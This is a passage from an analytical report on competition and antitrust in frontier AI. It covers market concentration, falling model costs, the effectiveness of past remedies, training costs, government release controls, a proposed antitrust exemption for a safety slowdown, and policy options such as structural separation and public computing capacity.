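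Use of consumer assistants is nevertheless concentrated. Fideres puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at about 85% in May 2025 and 91% a year later. The figures come from a website called Command Linux, which is weak evidence for a six-point rise. But if the level is roughly right, the market is highly concentrated however the three divide it, since even an equal split of 91% would give a concentration index of about 2,760, well above the American threshold of 1,800.

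Business customers have been more willing to switch suppliers. Fideres cites figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, according to which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business access to models by 2025. OpenAI kept a large lead among consumers.

### A fivefold price fall during the WhatsApp case

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The Commission issued its WhatsApp order 237 days (0.65 years) after Meta announced the ban. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of 13^0.65, or about 5.3, over that period. An answer that cost one euro cent to generate in October 2025 would have cost about 0.19 cents when the Commission issued the order.

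The rate depends on the task and on how new the capability is. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At those rates, the cost would fall about 16-fold and 2.7-fold over 237 days. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, so the figure of five is only a rough guide.

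Falling prices benefit customers but are weak evidence about market power, which depends on how far a company can keep its price above its costs and on whether rivals can enter. Suppose a developer's cost per task falls from 50 cents to 5 cents, and it cuts its price from $1 to 20 cents. Customers pay a fifth of what they did, but the price is now four times the cost instead of twice. Prices can also be low because investors are covering a developer's losses, and that support may not last.

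In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI made both the expensive model, o3, and the one that matched its score for about 1/725 of the cost less than eighteen months later, so no rival displaced a leader. Competition may have pushed OpenAI to cut its price, but better technology could have lowered it anyway. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten frontier developers less than they appear to, because the developers' own models are getting cheaper at every level of performance.

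Roodman and Bye suggest that market power might show up in their data when a company first reaches a new level of performance. The company may be able to charge a premium until competition and better technology bring the price down, which would give it some market power, but only briefly.

The WhatsApp case was about access to users, a problem that cheaper models do not solve. As models get cheaper, a charge for reaching users becomes a larger part of a competitor's costs. Meta's lowest European fee for rival assistants was 4.9 cents a message. If an answer cost one cent to generate, the fee would make up 83% of the developer's cost for that message. If it cost 0.19 cents, the fee would make up 96%.

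### Whether markets correct themselves sooner

Barnett (2026) argues in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that leading digital companies often lose their positions suddenly, and that antitrust authorities have little reason to intervene in AI at this stage. He cites Nokia and BlackBerry, which lost the phone market to Apple and Android, and services such as ChatGPT that now threaten Google in search.

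ChatGPT is strong evidence for this view. By the time the American limits on Google's contracts took effect in February 2026, ChatGPT's search function had more than 120 million monthly users in the EU. None of the European orders had produced a challenger of that size. The Meta case also fits, because TikTok reached America six years after Facebook bought Instagram and seven years before the court ruled.

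But markets can be slower than courts. Google began to favour its own shopping service in January 2008. The Commission issued its order after nine and a half years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT after almost fifteen. In the Microsoft case, the market never corrected the position at issue, since Windows still ran on about nine in ten PCs when the judgment expired. Phones made that position less important, but this helped phone buyers more than people who still needed a PC.

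Some of Barnett's examples are also less reassuring than they look. Apple and Google replaced the old phone companies within a few years but have supplied the operating systems for nearly all smartphones ever since. Barnett also cites Cisco, once the world's most valuable company, whose shares collapsed after March 2000, but a fall in share price does not mean that a company has lost its market.

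A new product can also need something the incumbent controls. Google turned down OpenAI's request for access to its search results. ChatGPT grew without them, but a challenger with less money or a less distinctive product might not have.

### Whether late action misses the tipping point

Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, expect late enforcement to fail. Data and network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, can strengthen a leader until the market tips in its favor. They argue that keeping a market open is much easier than reopening it. They cite a study of 209 failed platforms, most of which lasted about five years. They contrast these with the largest technology companies, which have kept their positions through years of lawsuits and new rules.

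What happened to Netscape and Novell supports Stucke and Ezrachi, since both companies had lost most of their customers before the orders against Microsoft could help. Their claim that Meta still dominates personal social networks is less well supported, because a judge rejected that market definition in November 2025.

Of these cases, AT&T fits the tipping argument least well. Western Electric kept its captive customers until the break-up in 1984, but other manufacturers quickly won orders afterwards. An asset that lasts for decades gives its owner a long time to exclude competitors, but a late enforcement order can still open the asset to any that have survived.

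How long an authority has to act therefore depends more on how long capable competitors can survive than on how often the leading model changes. OpenAI and Anthropic can probably survive much longer than Netscape could. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Smaller developers have far less time. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so most newcomers have to rent capacity, often from companies that build competing models.

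Lock-in could leave even well-funded rivals less time to compete. Fideres warns that businesses are building workflows, software connections and staff training around particular models, so a competitor may eventually have to be dramatically better to win them over. It also notes that AI could make switching easier by converting those workflows automatically. Anthropic's gains among business customers suggest that this market has not tipped, but many of those customers were probably choosing a supplier for the first time.

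### What separated the remedies that worked

A study for the Commission reviewed twelve of its past antitrust cases. Tosini and Whelan (2025), who helped write the study, report in *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* that companies fully implemented three-quarters of the remedies, but that fewer than half of all the remedies were fully effective. According to Ritz and colleagues, two-thirds of the purely behavioural remedies fell short. The study drew mainly on interviews and left out Google Shopping and Android because appeals were pending. Structural remedies did better, but nearly all those the Commission adopted in the period concerned energy companies, so it is uncertain whether they would work as well in AI.

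Simple remedies have worked better than complex ones. Once in force, the Bell patent licences and the break-up needed little further cooperation from AT&T, and the WhatsApp order only restored old terms, but the order on Microsoft's protocols depended on documents that the company had yet to write. A simple remedy can still fail, however, as the version of Windows without a media player was easy to produce but hardly sold.

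Defendants usually design remedies that protect the business they care about most, as Google did with its shopping auction and its first offer of search data. Turkey's competition authority achieved more by rejecting Google's first set of new contracts. A defendant's proposal can still do a lot of good, as AT&T's offer to license its patents did, though that offer hardly affected telephone equipment, where AT&T wanted to keep its customers.

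In the Commission's study, however, Tosini and Whelan found fewer implementation problems when companies had offered the remedies themselves than when the Commission had imposed them. Companies may carry out their own proposals more willingly. Another possible reason is that the Commission must consult the market about a company's offer but not about a remedy it imposes. The study recommends market testing for both, which would let authorities use the defendant's technical knowledge while giving rivals a chance to point out flaws before the order takes effect.

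Competitors' readiness seems to explain several of the largest differences in results. Yandex was already a strong competitor when Google had to loosen its contracts in Russia and Turkey, whereas few people chose the smaller search engines on the EU's menus. Poke could return to WhatsApp within two days of the order because it already had a working product. An authority cannot create a strong competitor, but it can choose to open something that existing competitors can use.

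Monitoring matters most when the defendant must keep doing something it doesn't want to do. Routine checks on new PCs should have caught Microsoft's fourteen-month failure to show its browser menu. Tosini and Whelan note that the Commission has not appointed a monitoring trustee in a prohibition case since the 2004 Microsoft server decision. The EU court objected to the powers that decision gave the trustee and to making Microsoft pay for the work. But even close monitoring cannot make an order effective if few competitors want to use it, as the American protocol programme showed.

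## Concentration that arises without unlawful conduct

Faster courts can only help if a company has broken the law. Frontier AI could shrink to two or three developers without anyone breaking it, because few companies can afford to train the best models. Developers can also keep their strongest models to themselves, and governments can decide which ones reach the market. Competition law covers little of this. In 2026, AI companies asked for an exemption from it so that they could slow down together.

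### What a frontier model costs

Developers pay much of the cost of a model before anyone uses it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a very large fixed cost for training, a much smaller one for adapting the model to a particular job, and a low cost for each further use. It cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and research showing that such costs had been growing two- to threefold a year. At that pace, training a frontier model in 2026 would cost between $1 billion and $3.5 billion. These figures cover only the final training run, not trial runs or salaries.

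Running the whole business costs far more. Anthropic's securities filing shows quarterly revenue of $17 billion, a small operating loss and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

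High fixed costs favour large companies, which can spread them over more customers. If training costs $10 billion a year, a developer with 100 million paying customers has to recover $100 a year from each, and one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The same model can write code, translate contracts and plan holidays, so a developer that enters another industry doesn't have to train a new one.

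### How many developers a market can support

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, use a standard formula for the number of firms that can cover their costs when anyone may enter a market. They apply it to firms that buy AI, but the same arithmetic works for developers:

number of firms = market revenue × share left after running costs ÷ fixed cost per firm

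Suppose customers spend $240 billion a year on frontier models, half of that money pays for running the models, and each developer spends $30 billion a year on training and research. The remaining $120 billion then supports four developers of equal size. The other rows show how the result changes with different invented figures.

| Scenario | Revenue | Share left after running costs | Fixed cost per developer | Developers supported |
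|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $240 billion | 50% | $30 billion | 4 |
| Fixed costs triple, revenue doubles | $480 billion | 50% | $90 billion | 2 |
| Fixed costs triple, revenue quadruples | $960 billion | 50% | $90 billion | 5 |
| Prices fall by a third, usage stays the same | $160 billion | 25% | $30 billion | 1 |

The outcome therefore depends on whether revenue or training costs grow faster, which Korinek and Vipra thought was unclear in 2024. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its growth then slowed to about 47% a quarter, which would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

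The last row of the table is more worrying because fierce price competition can itself reduce the number of developers. Korinek and Vipra report that prices in 2024 barely covered running costs, so investors were paying for the training. They compare this with the early internet platforms, which lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Merger law might not stop them, because American courts can allow a harmful merger if the company for sale would otherwise fail and has no other reasonable buyer.

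Predictions of this kind have gone wrong once. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, sixteen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within seventeen months of its founding. The formula also leaves out companies such as Google and Meta, which can fund their models from advertising profits. Language models have weaker network effects than social networks, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT.

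### Using AI to build AI

Developers also use their models to speed up work on the next ones. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could let the leading laboratory keep extending its lead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

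Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another and its internal tools let it work one and a half times as fast. After a year it has done as much work as its rival would in eighteen months, and its lead has doubled to a year. The gap would stop growing if further progress became harder, or if the leader were willing to sell its rival equally good tools.

### Strong models that nobody can buy

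In November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

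A competition authority would struggle to define a market for a model that its developer uses only internally, because the usual price-rise test doesn't work without a price or customers. The Digital Markets Act counts users, and an internal model has none. A rival could complain about the refusal to sell, but courts seldom order a company to open something it has never offered to outsiders. If the developer uses the model to produce better software or medicines, it may lawfully win those markets too.

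Authorities have stronger grounds to intervene once a developer gives selected partners access to a model. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. The European Commission could treat such favouritism as an abuse if the developer were dominant, but the head start would end long before the Commission reached a decision.

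Outspending competitors is also lawful in most circumstances. In *Weyerhaeuser* (2007), where a sawmill company was accused of driving up log prices, the Supreme Court held that overbidding for supplies is unlawful only if it makes the buyer sell its own product below cost and the buyer will probably recover the losses later. A start-up that could not get chips because a larger developer had bought them would have to prove both. Korinek and Vipra point out that it is hard to tell whether a price is below cost in a young industry with high fixed costs. It is even harder to show that a developer will recover its losses when the technical lead changes every few months.

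A competition authority cannot assume that a market with few firms has failed. *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers. In frontier AI, efficiency and market failure may both explain concentration, since the company with the best model is often also one of the few that can afford to develop the next one.

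### When the government controls releases

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has seen officials force a competitor's models off the market has a strong reason to join the framework.

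PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that large technology companies had bet on President Trump's hands-off approach and did not expect the shift in policy. Some in the industry, it says, now yearn for the kind of regulation President Biden favoured.

If a model leads for four months, a 30-day review would use up a quarter of that time. All frontier developers would lose that time, but the largest can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff over far more revenue. They also learn what reviewers expect by going through the process. A newcomer can't easily find out, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

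Government control does not always protect the leaders, though. The June withdrawal affected one of them and gave its competitors nineteen days to win over its customers. The greater danger is that a developer's position starts to depend on its relations with officials. American antitrust law offers no remedy for that, because it does not apply to the federal government's decisions. Companies may also lobby for rules that burden their rivals, a right the Supreme Court has protected since 1961.

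### The request for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and for an exemption from the usual ban on competitors working together. He warned that in as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies took the idea to Congress and federal regulators.

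Developers had reason to worry that an agreement to delay new models would be illegal, because it would restrict what customers can buy, as a cartel does. Good intentions may not be a defence. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. On 21 September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already illegally agreed to slow down, at the expense of their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

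American officials were hostile to the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would then let the established companies stop competing. The administration made the same accusation with the phrase "moat-digging", a moat being investors' term for anything that protects a business from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they propose a way to structure talks on safety.

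Congress had been more receptive. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would benefit whoever was ahead when it began. But developers can profit from a slowdown and still be right about the danger, which his objection does not address.

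In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption written by Congress. One cited industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

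A letter from the department would not, however, stop private suits like the one filed in September, or the triple damages they can bring. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1984 with a law to encourage joint research. Companies that register a research venture can be liable only for actual damages, and courts must weigh the venture's benefits. Extending that protection to specific safety work, such as shared tests, would be wiser than a general permission to slow down.

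### Whether competition makes AI safer

Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may tempt developers to cut corners on safety to get ahead. Suppose two developers would both prefer to test their new models for another three months. Either could lawfully wait on its own, but it might lose customers to the other, so neither does. Korinek and Vipra write that society might have to give up some of the benefits of competition if AI became dangerous enough.

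Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, while also raising concerns about the need for regulation. One reason to agree is that customers can leave a developer whose models give false answers or leak their data. A flaw in one model also does less damage if many people use others. But customers may have no reason to switch when the harm falls on outsiders, such as when a customer's AI agent accidentally disrupts somebody else's network. Competition can therefore improve everyday reliability and still make developers less careful about rare disasters.

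A public rule that applied to every developer could slow the race without a private agreement. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, doubts that enforcement by courts and regulators after the event is enough. If it were, he argues, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for products such as building materials and electrical goods. If the largest AI developers write the standard, however, Ferguson's concern about newcomers would apply again.

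The conflict is sharpest over sharing. To weaken the feedback loop, Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to disclose research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' most intelligent tools. They made this conditional on safety, but in 2024 they considered the models then available quite safe for most purposes. The Axios report suggests that this is no longer true of the strongest models. A developer that shares a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, and someone could steal them from any recipient. Access through the developer's own servers is safer because the developer can monitor it and cut it off, but this also leaves the leader in control.

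### Four proposals beyond current law

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose structural separation, among other measures, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Applied to cloud computing, it would bar companies that rent out computing power from also developing models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have to sell one of the two businesses, and whoever owned the cloud business would have no model of its own to favour when chips were short. The EU's new cloud designations do not remove the incentive for cloud companies to favour their own models.

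But separation could leave fewer developers at the frontier. Google's model division would lose the advertising profits and custom chips that help it compete, and would need outside investors, as OpenAI does. Korinek and Vipra add that an integrated company can charge less because it does not pay a supplier's profit margin. America would probably need a new law to require separation, and a 2021 bill to impose a similar ban on online platforms never reached a vote of the full House. AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so, so five years from bill to separation would be quick.

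Korinek and Vipra favour non-discrimination duties like those for electricity companies, which must charge similar customers the same price for the same service. Such a duty would prevent a model developer from giving better terms to its own products or to a favoured partner. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the expected productivity gains from AI depend on broad access to powerful and affordable tools. In the EU, such a duty would probably require an amendment to the Digital Markets Act, which could take three to five years.

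A duty to treat customers equally would not stop an AI supplier from charging all of them a high price. By Athey and Scott Morton's formula, an industry with sales of $10 billion, a 20% margin and fixed costs of $10 million per firm supports 200 firms. If an AI supplier charges every firm another $10 million a year for access, only 100 can survive. Capping that fee alone would not solve the problem, because the supplier could raise its charge for each use instead. Athey and Scott Morton therefore want policy to restrain both charges, though they warn that tight limits could discourage investment in AI. A developer could also comply with an equal-treatment duty by withholding its best model from all customers.

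Market investigations come closest to filling the legal gap, because they let an authority examine a whole market and order changes without proving that anyone broke the law. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended giving the European Commission a similar power, partly to deal with companies that avoid competing with each other even though they have no explicit agreement. Britain already has such a power. Its competition authority used it in March 2009, after a two-year investigation, to order the airport company BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one Scottish airport. BAA sold Gatwick that year but kept Stansted until 2013, after a series of appeals.

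Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the event cannot keep pace with technology markets. A market investigation could start earlier because it does not depend on an offence, and it could end with an order to reserve computing capacity for independent developers. The investigation would still take about two years, plus any appeals. Britain's investigation of cloud computing took nearly 22 months and ended only in the recommendation to consider Strategic Market Status.

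Public computing capacity would lower the cost of entry directly. Narechania and Sitaraman support a public option for AI, and Korinek and Vipra mention the American government's National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource as a way to help university researchers. The European Commission went further in February 2025 by announcing a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. A large data centre takes roughly two years to build once the developer has money, land and electricity.

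The planned sums are small beside private spending. €20 billion is about 3% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts across all the sites. Capacity on this scale could support academic research, safety testing and smaller models. Training a frontier model on it would probably require a government to give most of the capacity to one developer, so officials would be choosing who gets to compete.
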